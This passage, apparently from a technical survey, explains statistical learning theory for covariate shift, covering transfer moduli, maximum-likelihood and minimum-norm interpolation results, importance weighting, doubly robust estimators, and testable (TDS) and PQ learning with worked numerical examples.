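As r goes to zero, δ(r) approaches the largest target error of functions that fit the source almost perfectly. This limit is the part of the target error that source data alone cannot rule out. It is zero in both threshold problems. In the earlier example with a gap in the training inputs, the limit is 1/4 if the true cut-off is in the middle of the gap and 1/2 if it is at the edge. The smallest worst-case error a learner can guarantee there is 1/4, so the limit can be up to twice that, depending on the true cut-off.

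### Adding a few target labels

When the limit is above zero, target labels can reduce the risk. In the realizable case, the strong modulus δ(s, r) is the largest target error among functions with target error at most s and source error at most r. The target sample determines s and the source sample determines r. The strong modulus is never larger than s or δ(r), and is sometimes far smaller than both.

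Johansson and colleagues' square is such a case. A rule on the horizontal coordinate fits the source as well as the true rule on the vertical coordinate, but it fails on the whole target. If H contains every rule that puts a threshold on one coordinate, in either direction, the ordinary modulus has a limit of one.

But every horizontal rule with source error below 1/2 has a target error of at least 1/2, so a few target labels are enough to exclude those rules. The remaining vertical rules have equal source and target errors, so the strong modulus is r for r < s < 1/2. Once the target labels have identified the right coordinate, the large source sample locates the threshold precisely. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a similar regression example, in which two features are identical in the source but independent in the target.

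The two samples do not always complement each other like this. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that if both the class and the loss are convex, as in ordinary linear regression, δ(s, r) is always the smaller of s and δ(r). If one function has low source error but high target error, and another has low error on both, gradually mixing them traces a path of functions that keeps the source error low and passes through every target error in between. Target labels can therefore remove the worst functions, but they leave others whose target error is just below s. In the square, no such path connects the horizontal and vertical rules.

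### Averages and smoothness in place of a supremum

PAC-Bayesian bounds replace the worst pair of functions with an average over a probability distribution π on H. Cortes and colleagues describe the 2013 bound by Germain and colleagues as using a weighted version of the discrepancy. A short identity explains the appeal. Draw two functions independently from π. With two labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

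average error = ½ · (average disagreement) + (probability that both are wrong).

Developers need neither labels nor a worst-case search to measure how much the disagreement term changes from source to target. Suppose π is uniform over cut-offs from 0.49 to 0.51 in the narrow-source problem. The average source error is 0.05. Half the average disagreement changes by 0.03, and the probability that both functions are wrong changes by 0.015. Treating both changes as increases gives an upper bound of 0.095 on the average target error. Both terms actually fall, so the average target error is 0.005.

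The problem is the probability that both functions are wrong, which depends on target labels. If π puts all its weight on functions that agree with one another and are wrong on the entire target, they have no disagreement on the source or the target, yet the average target error is one. Zhang and colleagues raise this kind of objection to the PAC-Bayesian approach, which leaves a term that developers cannot compute and must assume is small for every π. Realizability does not remove the problem, because π can put little weight near f even when f belongs to H.

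Transport-based bounds rely on smoothness instead. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn the source distribution into the target. If the loss changes slowly from one input to the next, moving the inputs a short way cannot change the average loss much. Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2025 paper gives a version for squared error. It assumes that f belongs to H, that all functions in H take values between −M and M, and that none has a slope steeper than L. The squared difference between h and f then has a slope of at most 8ML, so

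target error ≤ source error + 8ML · W.

If the same derivation uses only the slopes of the learned function and the true function f, 4M times the sum of those two slopes replaces 8ML. The bound then needs no supremum over H. Developers can estimate W from unlabelled inputs and may be able to bound the learned function's slope, but they have to assume a limit on the slope of f.

This works best when the inputs move only slightly and the functions are smooth. With M = 1 and slopes of at most 2, a shift that moves every input by 0.001 adds at most 0.016 to the squared error. Between the narrow window and the full range, however, W is 0.225, so the same slopes give an added term of 3.6, close to the maximum possible squared error of 4. A function that rises from −1 to 1 within the window has a slope of at least 20 somewhere, which gives an added term of at least 36. W is also the same in both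 directions, so, like the classical discrepancy, it is no smaller for the easy transfer than for the hard one.

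## What particular training procedures learn when the true function is in the class

The bounds in the previous section hold for every function with a small source error, regardless of how the learner found it. But a given training procedure tends to produce some of these functions more than others, and an analysis of that procedure can take this into account. Most results of this kind are for regression, where the label is a number and the loss is the squared error, because the calculations can be nearly exact in that setting.

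### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a model with a fixed number of parameters. It chooses the parameter values under which the training labels are most probable. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, this is ordinary least squares.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, analysed this procedure when it sees only labelled source data. They assume a well-specified model, which is the counterpart of realizability for noisy labels: some parameter setting θ* gives the true probability of every label. With n training examples, the excess target loss (the loss beyond that of θ*) is then at most of order

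Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices for the source and target. They measure how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from θ* in each direction. A steep rise on the source means that the training data fix the parameters accurately in that direction. A steep rise on the target means that a parameter error in that direction is expensive. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product, so it totals the cost over all directions.

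Two textbook approximations lead to the formula. In a large sample, the error in the fitted parameters θ̂ has covariance I_P⁻¹/n. Close to θ*, the excess target loss is ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I_Q (θ̂ − θ*). Averaging the second expression over the first gives Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/(2n). Ge and colleagues proved that a bound of this form holds for finite samples under four conditions:

- The slope and curvature of the average training loss at θ* are close to their expected values.
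- The loss has a bounded third derivative, so its curvature changes slowly.
- The training loss has a single local minimum, which is also the global one.
- The sample exceeds a threshold that grows as a power of the number of parameters and also depends on the shift.

These results put no limit on the density ratio, the target density at an input divided by the source density. If the true function is linear, a linear function learned from the source data is still correct far from that data. Suppose ten features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, and the target moves their joint mean by a distance of 10. The total variation distance is then within one millionth of its maximum, but the trace is only 10² + 10 = 110. With 100,000 examples and unit noise, the excess squared error is therefore about 0.0011.

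They prove a matching lower bound. For any procedure, some parameter setting in a given region makes the average excess loss at least Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/(50n). They assume that both Fisher matrices are invertible and vary smoothly, and that the target loss is convex. P and Q are fixed in advance, so the bound applies even to a procedure that knows both distributions exactly. Unlabelled target inputs can therefore improve on maximum likelihood by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

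### A regression with a large discrepancy

A small linear regression example shows how far this is from the classical bound. Two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.1 in the source and 0.1 and 1 in the target. The noise has variance 1, and there are 1,000 training examples. The Fisher matrices are the covariance matrices of the features, diag(1, 0.1) for the source and diag(0.1, 1) for the target.

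Least squares estimates the first weight with an error variance of 1/1,000 = 0.001. The second feature varies less in training, so the error variance of its weight is 1/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.01. On the target, the excess squared error averages

0.1 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010.

Without a shift it would be 0.002. The shift makes the error five times as large, but it still falls in proportion to 1/n.

For the classical bound, let H contain the linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most 1. The squared-loss discrepancy uses average squared differences between predictions instead of disagreement rates. The weights (0, 1) and (0, −1) give predictions whose average squared difference is 4 in the target and 0.4 in the source, so the discrepancy is 3.6 for every n. A bound of 3.6 rules out very little, because no function in H can have an excess target error above 4.

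Even the transfer modulus is somewhat loose here. The largest ratio of target to source variance is 10, so the modulus allows a target error of 0.02, which would occur if all the source error came from the second weight. Least squares spreads its source error evenly over the two weights. The difference can be large when there are many features. If one of 100 features has ten times as much variance in the target as in the source, and the others have the same variance in both, 10,000 examples give a target error of about 0.011, while the modulus allows 0.1.

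Ge and colleagues also analyzed logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each of two labels. If all the inputs move a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the labels, the trace is still of order d + r², where d is the number of features. The true weight in that direction is zero, but the procedure estimates it with a small error, which matters more as r grows.

They argue that their setting is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any true function, but that helps with only one of the theorem's conditions. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many global minima, and its training set is unlikely to exceed the required size, which grows as a power of the parameter count. The theorem is convincing evidence about small models fitted to plenty of data, but much weaker evidence about large networks.

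### Two features that training cannot separate

The trace grows as the source information in some direction falls, and the formula no longer applies if the source has no information there. Suppose the features are readings from two thermometers that are side by side during training and in different rooms at test. After rescaling, both readings have mean 0 and variance 1. They are identical in training and independent at test. The label is the first reading, without noise, so the true weights are (1, 0). H again contains the weights of length at most 1.

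The discrepancy of 4 comes from the weights (0.71, −0.71) and their negatives, which both predict zero on every training input because the two readings cancel. Any learner that uses the training labels would reject them.

Weights fit the training data perfectly if they add up to 1. Within H, these are (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1, and their target error is 2(1 − t)². The worst perfect fit is (0, 1), which uses only the wrong thermometer. Its target error is 2, twice the error from always predicting zero. The perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm is (1/2, 1/2), with an error of 0.5, and the true function, (1, 0), has an error of 0. More training data doesn't change these errors, because every new example gives the same equation.

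What the learner ends up with therefore depends on its preference among perfect fits. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in proportion to the training inputs. Here both features of every input are equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights never changes, and the starting point decides the outcome:

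| Starting weights | Weights after training | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 |
| (1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (−1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) | 2 |

The first row is an example of a general pattern. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that methods of this type, given a suitable starting point, often converge to a perfect fit of minimum norm, meaning the smallest weights by some measure of size. Whether that is good depends on the true function. If the label were the average of the two readings, the same procedure would make no errors. A procedure that used as few features as possible would choose one thermometer, but the training data could not determine which.

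The training data would look the same if the true weights were (0, 1). Any prediction rule has an average target error of at least 0.5 over the two cases, and the minimum-norm fit, (1/2, 1/2), has an error of exactly 0.5 in both, so no rule has a better worst-case guarantee. A learner that has to allow for both cases therefore can't avoid 0.5 of the discrepancy of 4.

If the two readings had a correlation of 0.99 in training instead of 1, the Fisher matrix would be invertible and the trace would be about 100. With unit noise, the target error would be about 0.1 after 1,000 examples and would keep falling with more. With enough data, even a tiny amount of independent variation in the source identifies the true function.

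### Minimum-norm fits in many dimensions

The minimum-norm fit that Zhou and colleagues studied reproduces even the errors in the training labels and still predicts well. This is called benign overfitting, and it occurs when a few "signal" directions have large variance and very many "noise" directions have small variance. The fit uses the noise directions to absorb the label errors. A new input is nearly at right angles to all the training inputs in those directions, so the absorbed errors hardly affect its prediction.

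Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, worked out what happens when the test inputs have different variances. Let there be k signal directions, and let R be the effective number of noise directions (simply their number, if they all have the same variance). The target multiplies the variance of the signal directions by α and that of the noise directions by β. The part of the target error that comes from label noise is then about

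α · k/n + β · n/R

times the noise variance, up to constant factors. In their experiments this part dominated whenever the source met the conditions for benign overfitting.

Under this formula, one and the same shift can help or hurt. Take n = 1,000, k = 10 and unit noise, and suppose the target doubles the signal variance and cuts the noise-direction variance to a tenth:

| Noise directions | Error without shift | Error with shift |
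|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

With 20,000 noise directions, most of the error comes from those directions, so the shift cuts the error by more than half. With ten million, they contribute almost nothing, and the increase in signal variance doubles the error.

Mallinar and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with linear models that fit the training labels perfectly. Accuracy rose when they blurred the test pictures, which removes variance from the noise directions, and fell when they added random noise, which increases that variance. These data violate two of the theorem's assumptions, since no linear function produces the labels and the source and target don't have the same directions of variation.

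Neural networks followed the pattern only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. Otherwise, even the "beneficial" shifts raised the error above its unshifted level, though by less than the harmful ones. Network width made no difference, so the number of input dimensions seems to be what matters. Practical deep learning usually has many parameters but fewer input dimensions than examples.

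Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, removed the assumption about shared directions. They found that only the overall size of the target's variance in the noise directions matters, not how it is spread among them. If that overall variance is no larger than in the source and the shift in the signal directions is moderate, the error falls at the same rate as without a shift.

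If it is much larger, the target error depends heavily on the training procedure. Tang and colleagues constructed a source with k directions of variance 1, roughly √n directions of variance about 1/√n and no variance elsewhere, where n is the number of training examples. Their target has variance 1 in every direction, and the true function uses only the first k. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, has a target error of at least order 1/√n for any strength of penalty. Principal component regression finds the k directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits weights only for those. Its target error is of order 1/n. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the error is at least 0.01 for ridge regression and about 0.0001 for principal component regression.

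Ridge regression leaves small errors in the weights of the minor directions, which add little to the source error but much to the target error. Principal component regression sets those weights to zero. In this problem the discrepancy over weights of length at most 1 is close to 4, or exactly 4 if some direction has no source variance. Like the support vector machine in the reversed square problem, principal component regression succeeds because its inductive bias happens to match the true function.

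A preference for small weights is not always best either. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) cites a result that a negative ridge penalty, which rewards larger weights, can be optimal under distribution shift.

### Additive models and simple features

A model may learn some parts of the truth much more accurately than others. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, asked whether a shift in an easily learned feature does less damage. In their model, the label is

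a(u) + b(v) + noise,

where a comes from a simple class of functions and b from a richer one. For example, u might be the weight that a walking robot carries and v a camera image of the ground. The learner fits both functions together by least squares on source data.

Let B be the largest density ratio for the pair (u, v), and B_v the largest for v alone. The standard argument bounds the target error by B times the source error. But if the fitted a is much more accurate than the fitted b, then most of the source error depends only on v, and the shift in v alone can multiply it by at most B_v. Up to constants and logarithms, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the target error by

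B · ( simple rate + (complex rate)² + σ²/n ) + B_v · complex rate,

where each rate is the error with which the learner could fit a function from that class, and σ² is the noise variance. The large factor B now multiplies only the square of the complex rate.

If B = 100, B_v = 2, σ² = 1 and n = 10,000, with a simple rate of 5/n and a complex rate of 1/√n, the standard bound is about 1.05 and the new bound is about 0.09. For finite classes, however, the general theorem is no better than the standard argument, and improving the bound requires extra conditions.

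Correlation between u and v makes the proof difficult. If v partly predicts u, the learner can move some of a(u) into b(v) without changing its predictions on the source, so the training data do not fully determine a. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore assume that whenever v can predict an error in the fitted a, the richer class contains a function that cancels it. They call this their only non-standard assumption. It holds, for instance, if u and v are independent and the class allows adding constants, or if everything is linear and Gaussian. The theorem also requires B to be finite, which excludes the two thermometers.

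They report a matching pattern in networks trained on synthetic data, image benchmarks and imitation learning tasks. The networks were more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones, where a feature is "simple" if a model relying on it generalizes well without a shift. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, but the result suggests which shifts developers should worry about.

### Nearest neighbours after choosing a feature map

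All these results need the source data to contain some information about every direction that matters in the target. When the source and target occupy different regions, the learner needs another link between them. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that this link is a feature map, a function that turns each input into a list of features. The learner selects a map from a given collection and then labels each target input by a majority vote among the training examples with the closest features.

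They assume that at least one map in the collection has three properties. It keeps everything needed to classify the source, with a clear margin between the classes. It places every target input less than half that margin from some source input. Any source and target inputs it places that close together have the same correct label. With such a map and enough training examples, the nearest examples give the right answer.

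The learner has to identify this map from data, and how much data it needs depends on the problem. For example, suppose the inputs are points (u, v) in tight clusters, the label is 1 when v is positive, and one candidate map keeps only u while the other keeps only v.

- If the source has clusters at all four points (±1, ±1) and the target at (5, −1) and (5, 1), source data are enough. Keeping only u mixes the labels in the source, so the learner rejects that map.
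- If the source has clusters only at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), both maps separate the labels. With the same target, unlabelled inputs settle the matter, because keeping only u puts them at 5, far from any source input.
- If the target clusters are instead at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the problem is the same as in Johansson and colleagues' square. Only target labels can decide, and here a single one is enough.

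In general, source data suffice if every map that preserves the source classification also relates the target to the source correctly. Unlabelled target inputs suffice if this holds for every such map that also places the target near the source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that, for large samples, these conditions are both necessary and sufficient. When neither holds, the learner can choose the map with the fewest errors on a small labelled target sample. The published version, by Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), focuses on this case. It bounds the number of target labels needed using the "distance dimension", a new measure of the richness of the collection of maps, and works out the bounds for linear maps and neural networks.

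The discrepancy is too pessimistic in the first bullet's example. Let H contain every rule that puts a threshold on one coordinate. The discrepancy is one, because the rules "u is below 3" and "u is below 10" agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target. But every rule in H that fits the source also classifies the target correctly. This would not be true if H contained all straight boundaries, because the lines v = u/2 and v = −u/2 both fit the source perfectly but disagree on every target input. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that one coordinate is enough, which developers would need some reason to believe.

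### When importance weighting helps

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by its density ratio. Whether it helps depends mainly on whether the class contains the true function.

For example, a model might predict y = wx from inputs that are either 1 or 2. In the source, 90 per cent of inputs are 1, and in the target, 90 per cent are 2. The importance weights are therefore 1/9 for inputs of 1 and 9 for inputs of 2.

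If the truth is y = 2x plus unit noise, the model is well-specified, and both ordinary and weighted least squares converge to the right slope. The excess target error is about 2.8/n for ordinary least squares and 8.8/n for weighted least squares, which relies mostly on a tenth of the data.

If the true function is y = x² without noise, no slope fits both kinds of input. Ordinary least squares converges to a slope of 1.31, which minimizes source error but leaves a target error of 1.73 however much data is used. The weighted fit converges to a slope of 1.97, which gives a target error of 0.10, the lowest any slope can achieve.

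Ge and colleagues proved general versions of both results. In a well-specified model, their bound for weighted maximum likelihood is never smaller than their bound for ordinary maximum likelihood, and it also requires the density ratio to be bounded. In a misspecified model, ordinary maximum likelihood may converge to the wrong parameters, while the weighted version converges to the best ones. Their lower bound for the misspecified case covers only specially constructed problems, so they haven't shown that weighting is the best procedure in general.

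For models that can fit all the training data, weighting the training examples may have no effect. Tang and colleagues cite a 2022 result that gradient descent reaches the same fit whether or not the examples are weighted. This happens in the thermometer problem because a weighted step still changes both model weights by the same amount.

Recent methods are meant to keep the benefit of weighting while reducing its instability. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages models fitted with different degrees of weighting, so developers do not have to choose one. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights from a learned representation of the input instead of the input. If the representation keeps the information that matters for the labels, averaging the weights over the rest makes them less variable. The expected target error is then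 no higher to leading order, and under a further condition strictly lower in large samples, even in a misspecified model.

### Kernel classes and the cost of a hard limit

The optimality of maximum likelihood depends on the number of parameters being fixed. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) assumes instead that the true function belongs to a kernel class, which has infinitely many parameters and a norm that measures how rough a function is. The paper compares two ways of fitting such a class without importance weights. The first minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on the norm, and the second minimizes the training loss among functions whose norm is at most that of the true function.

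Without a shift, the penalized fit and the fit with a hard limit both achieve the best possible rate. With density ratios up to B, the penalized fit is still optimal up to logarithmic factors, provided that the penalty gets weaker as B grows. Setting the penalty requires knowing B but not the density ratio itself. For one common type of kernel, the penalized fit's target error is of order (B/n)^(2/3), while the hard-limit fit can have an error of order B³/n² or more. With a million examples and B = 10,000, these formulas give about 0.05 for the penalized fit and 1 for the hard-limit fit, ignoring constant factors.

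This result is surprising because the hard limit uses correct information about the truth. Without a shift, restricting a fit to a convex set that contains the truth can't make it worse. But the source inputs determine which function within the limit fits best, and that function may be far from the truth on inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the norm of the well-tuned penalized fit rose well above the truth's norm as B increased. So a smaller class that still contains f can increase the target error, even though it can only lower the discrepancy.

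When the density ratio has no upper limit, Ma and colleagues do weight the data, but they cap the weights at √(nV²), where V² is the average squared density ratio over the source. The penalized fit is then again optimal up to logarithmic factors. In their example, the source is Gaussian with variance 0.9 and the target is Gaussian with variance 1. The density ratio grows without limit far from the centre, but V² is only about 1.006, so the shift barely raises the error bound.

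These rates are for the hardest source and target that satisfy a given limit, so a particular pair may be easier. For smooth functions, *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives upper bounds specific to each pair, including when all the labels come from the source.

### Doubly robust estimators

In practice, developers have to estimate the density ratio, and importance weighting is sensitive to errors in that estimate. A doubly robust estimator adds a second safeguard. It starts from an estimated density ratio w(x) and a pilot function g(x), a preliminary prediction of the label. It then chooses the h in H that minimizes

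source average of w(x) · [ (y − h(x))² − (g(x) − h(x))² ] + target average of (g(x) − h(x))².

The last term treats the pilot's predictions as labels for the unlabelled target inputs. The first term uses the real source labels to correct the pilot's mistakes. If the pilot is perfect, the correction averages to zero for any weights. If the density ratio is perfect, the two terms containing g cancel on average, which leaves ordinary importance weighting.

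Lee and Ma (2025) proved the first finite-sample guarantees for this method in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*. When f belongs to H, the target error is at most four times the product of the errors in the density ratio and the pilot, plus terms for sampling and for the richness of H. For example, if these root-mean-square errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the product term is 0.08. If both errors fall at the slow rate of n^(−1/4), their product falls like 1/√n, as fast as the sampling terms.

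Those richness terms come from uniform convergence over H, so the theorem still has the difficulties with very flexible classes. For neural networks with limited weights, Lee and Ma give richness terms of order 1/√n, but the constant includes the product of the limits for all the layers and may be very large.

For well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, they state a faster rate of 1/n that holds however inaccurate the two preliminary estimates are. This seems too strong as stated, because if the estimated density ratio is zero everywhere, the source labels drop out of the formula and the procedure can only reproduce the pilot estimate, including its errors. The slope of the expected loss at the true function depends on the product of the two preliminary errors, so a rate of 1/n is plausible when that product is no larger than about 1/√n.

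Even then, the lower bound from Ge and colleagues applies, so in a well-specified model of this kind, a doubly robust estimator can improve on plain maximum likelihood on the source data by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor. It can help more when H is too rich for the maximum-likelihood theory to apply and developers can estimate either the density ratio or the labelling function well by other means.

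## Algorithms that test whether a shift is harmless before predicting

The procedures in the previous section always return a function, even when the source data contain little information about the target. A learner that can refuse has an easier task, because it only has to be right when it doesn't refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, built a model of learning around this option, known as TDS learning. The learner receives labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. It then either rejects the target sample or accepts it and returns a function h. In the realizable case it must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

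- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the target error Q(h≠f) is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every f in H and every target distribution Q. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but it still allows the learner to reject whenever Q differs from the source distribution P, even slightly. P must be a specified distribution, such as a Gaussian.

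The classical bound already gives a learner of this kind. The learner trains on the source, computes the sample discrepancy and accepts if the discrepancy is small. But all known ways to compute it take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Klivans and his co-authors wanted learners that run in polynomial time.

### A linear classifier, step by step

Their simplest case is the class of halfspaces through the origin, which label an input x by the sign of v·x for some direction v. Suppose the source is a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the required accuracy is ε = 0.05. The learner proceeds as follows:

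1. It finds a halfspace h that fits the training labels, with direction v̂. The theorem asks for a training set of order (d/ε)^(3/2), which is about 90,000 before constants and logarithms. Suppose this brings the source error down to 0.001.
2. It converts this error into an angle. Under a Gaussian, two halfspaces whose directions are θ radians apart disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. The true direction is therefore within 0.001π radians of v̂, or about 0.18 degrees.
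3. It checks whether any direction within 0.18 degrees of v̂ would change the label of each test input. Such a direction exists only if the line from the origin to the input makes an angle of 0.18 degrees or less with the learned boundary, so the check is a short calculation.
4. It rejects if more than 3ε/4 of the test inputs, or 3.75 per cent, have a label that could change. Otherwise it accepts and returns h.

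The true direction is among those considered in step 3, so h can be wrong only on inputs whose label could change. If the learner accepts, such inputs make up at most 3.75 per cent of the test sample, and with enough test inputs the remaining 1.25 per cent covers the sampling error. Without a shift, only about 2.5 per cent of inputs have a label that could change, so the learner accepts.

The same test can accept a very large shift. Suppose every test input moves 50 units directly away from the true boundary. The classical discrepancy is then above 0.95, because two halfspaces whose boundaries are almost perpendicular to the true one can enclose nearly all the target inputs in a thin wedge. Both halfspaces get about half the training labels wrong. None of the moved inputs is near the learned boundary, so the learner accepts, and h makes no errors on them.

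If the test inputs lie very close to the learned boundary, the learner rejects. Its classifier might still label them correctly, but the learner cannot confirm that from the training data.

The 2.5 per cent figure is pessimistic, since h errs on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs when there is no shift. Step 3 counts every input that at least one nearby halfspace would relabel, although each relabels at most 0.1 per cent of all inputs. In d dimensions, this inflates the figure by a factor of about √(2πd), which is about 25 here.

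A second algorithm by Klivans and colleagues avoids the inflation. It uses a test from earlier work that estimates low-order moments of the test inputs and certifies that each halfspace within the angle disagrees with h on at most a fraction of those inputs proportional to the angle. The algorithm also tolerates wrong labels. With suitable constants, it accepts any target that is isotropic (mean zero and equal variance in every direction) and log-concave, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. However, the theorem requires a test sample of order d⁴/(ε²δ), which is polynomial but still impractical in this example, where δ = 0.1 gives 400 billion inputs before constants.

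### The cost of the full discrepancy

The second test bounds the disparity discrepancy of h, with the supremum restricted to nearby halfspaces. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any neighbourhood N(h) of h, where N(h) is a set of functions in H. The resulting quantity, also called a localized discrepancy, bounds the target error in the usual way if training guarantees that f lies in N(h). A smaller neighbourhood is easier to test, but training must then locate f more precisely.

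The full discrepancy has no such starting point, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that computing it for halfspaces is NP-hard in the worst case.

Computing the discrepancy for halfspaces is hard because it would solve a known NP-hard problem, which is to tell apart labelled point sets that a halfspace nearly separates from those that no quadratic rule predicts much better than chance. Given such a set, let P̂ be uniform on the points labelled 1 and Q̂ uniform on those labelled 0. If a halfspace separates the two groups almost perfectly, it disagrees with a constant function on nearly all of one group and almost none of the other, so the discrepancy is close to one. Conversely, two halfspaces disagree exactly where a quadratic polynomial is negative, so a large discrepancy means that a quadratic rule predicts the labels well. This hardness result does not apply to efficient testers,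 which assume a well-behaved source and fix one of the two functions at h.

### Richer classes

For some classes, a tester can compare h with every function in H without searching through them. Write the labels as −1 and 1, so that Q(h≠g) = ½(1 − E_Q[hg]), where E_Q is the average over the target. Suppose that every g in H lies between two low-degree polynomials, p_down ≤ g ≤ p_up, whose average gap on the source is at most ε. The tester compares the source and target averages of all low-degree products of the input's coordinates, both alone and multiplied by h(x). If they match closely, then

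E_Q[hg] ≥ E_Q[h·p_up] − E_Q[p_up − p_down]

≈ E_P[h·p_up] − E_P[p_up − p_down]

≥ E_P[hg] − 2ε.

So h and g disagree at most about ε more often on the target than on the source. The polynomials enclose g at every input, so the argument needs no assumption about Q. But this tester rejects any shift that noticeably changes the averages, including the harmless shift that moves inputs 50 units away from the boundary.

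The table gives running times for several classes. The first three rows come from Klivans and colleagues and the others from Chandrasekaran and colleagues. "Balanced" means neither label is too rare on the source, and "uniform bits" means each coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

| Class | Source | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
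| All halfspaces | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Quadratic threshold rules | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
| Balanced convex sets that depend on k dimensions | Gaussian | Training: poly(d) · 2^poly(k/ε); testing: poly(d) · (k/ε)^O(k) |
| Balanced intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | Training: poly(d) · exp(O(k⁵/ε)); testing: polynomial in d, k and 1/ε |

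Halfspaces whose boundary misses the origin are harder to handle because the boundary may be far from the data. In 100 dimensions, a boundary 10 units from the origin leaves a fraction of about 10⁻²³ of the source on its far side. Every training label is then the same, so the learner cannot find the boundary's direction. It returns the constant label and uses moments up to degree O(log 1/ε) to check that few test inputs are far from the origin in any direction.

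Some of these running times are only of theoretical interest. When ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁹ is a billion, and k⁵/ε, which appears in an exponent, is 2,430 for three halfspaces.

For some other classes, TDS learning requires exponentially many examples. Klivans and colleagues proved that for monotone functions of d bits, or for convex sets under a Gaussian, any TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples once d is large. Ordinary learning of these classes to a fixed accuracy takes only about 2^√d time, so certifying a classifier on new data can be much harder than training it.

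### Test inputs near the boundary

For intersections of halfspaces, the tester mainly counts test inputs near the learned boundary. This is justified because, when the source error is small enough, h and f can disagree only near the boundary of h or far from the origin. Suppose they disagreed at some other input x. Then h would give the same label throughout a small ball around x, and because f is a balanced convex set, f would give x's label to at least a certain share of that ball. The two functions would disagree on all of that share, which would make the source error too large.

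The tester checks how many test inputs lie close to each of the k flat pieces of the boundary, and limits the number of distant inputs by checking that the data are not too spread out in any direction. It accepts every target distribution with bounded fourth moments and no sharp concentration along any direction. Such a target may have heavy tails or several separate clusters, and it need not resemble the source. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call a tester that accepts all such targets universal.

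Universality requires a far smaller source error, which explains the exponential training time. But testing takes little computation, so a developer with large resources could train the classifier and leave each user to run the test on local data.

### Refusing single inputs

Rejecting a whole test set is wasteful if only a few inputs are strange. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser introduced in 2020, the learner returns a classifier h and a selector that decides which inputs h should label. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

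- The probability that a target input passes the selector and h labels it wrongly is at most ε.
- The selector refuses at most a fraction ε of source inputs.

If 90 per cent of a hospital's new scans resemble the training scans and 10 per cent come from a faulty machine, the selector can refuse at most a fraction 0.1 + ε of the new scans. The guarantee is weaker for a harmless shift to new regions. In the problem with a narrow source and a wide target, 90 per cent of target inputs lie outside the source window, so the definition allows the selector to refuse all of them, even though the training labels determine their correct classifications.

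The original algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function for arbitrary labels, a task that is NP-hard even for simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when the source distribution can be anything. A PQ learner easily yields a TDS learner. To build a PQ learner from a TDS learner, they run the TDS learner on the data. If it accepts, the selector can let every input through.

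If the TDS learner rejects the target sample, that is evidence that the source and target samples differ, because the learner would have accepted a second sample from the source. If m source inputs are replaced with target inputs one at a time, at least one replacement must change the chance of rejection by at least about 1/m. That step gives a rule for telling a source input from a target input that does slightly better than guessing. The algorithm uses such rules to divide the input space and repeats the process in each part until the TDS learner accepts there or nearly all the inputs there come from one distribution. The selector refuses inputs in the parts that contain almost only target data.

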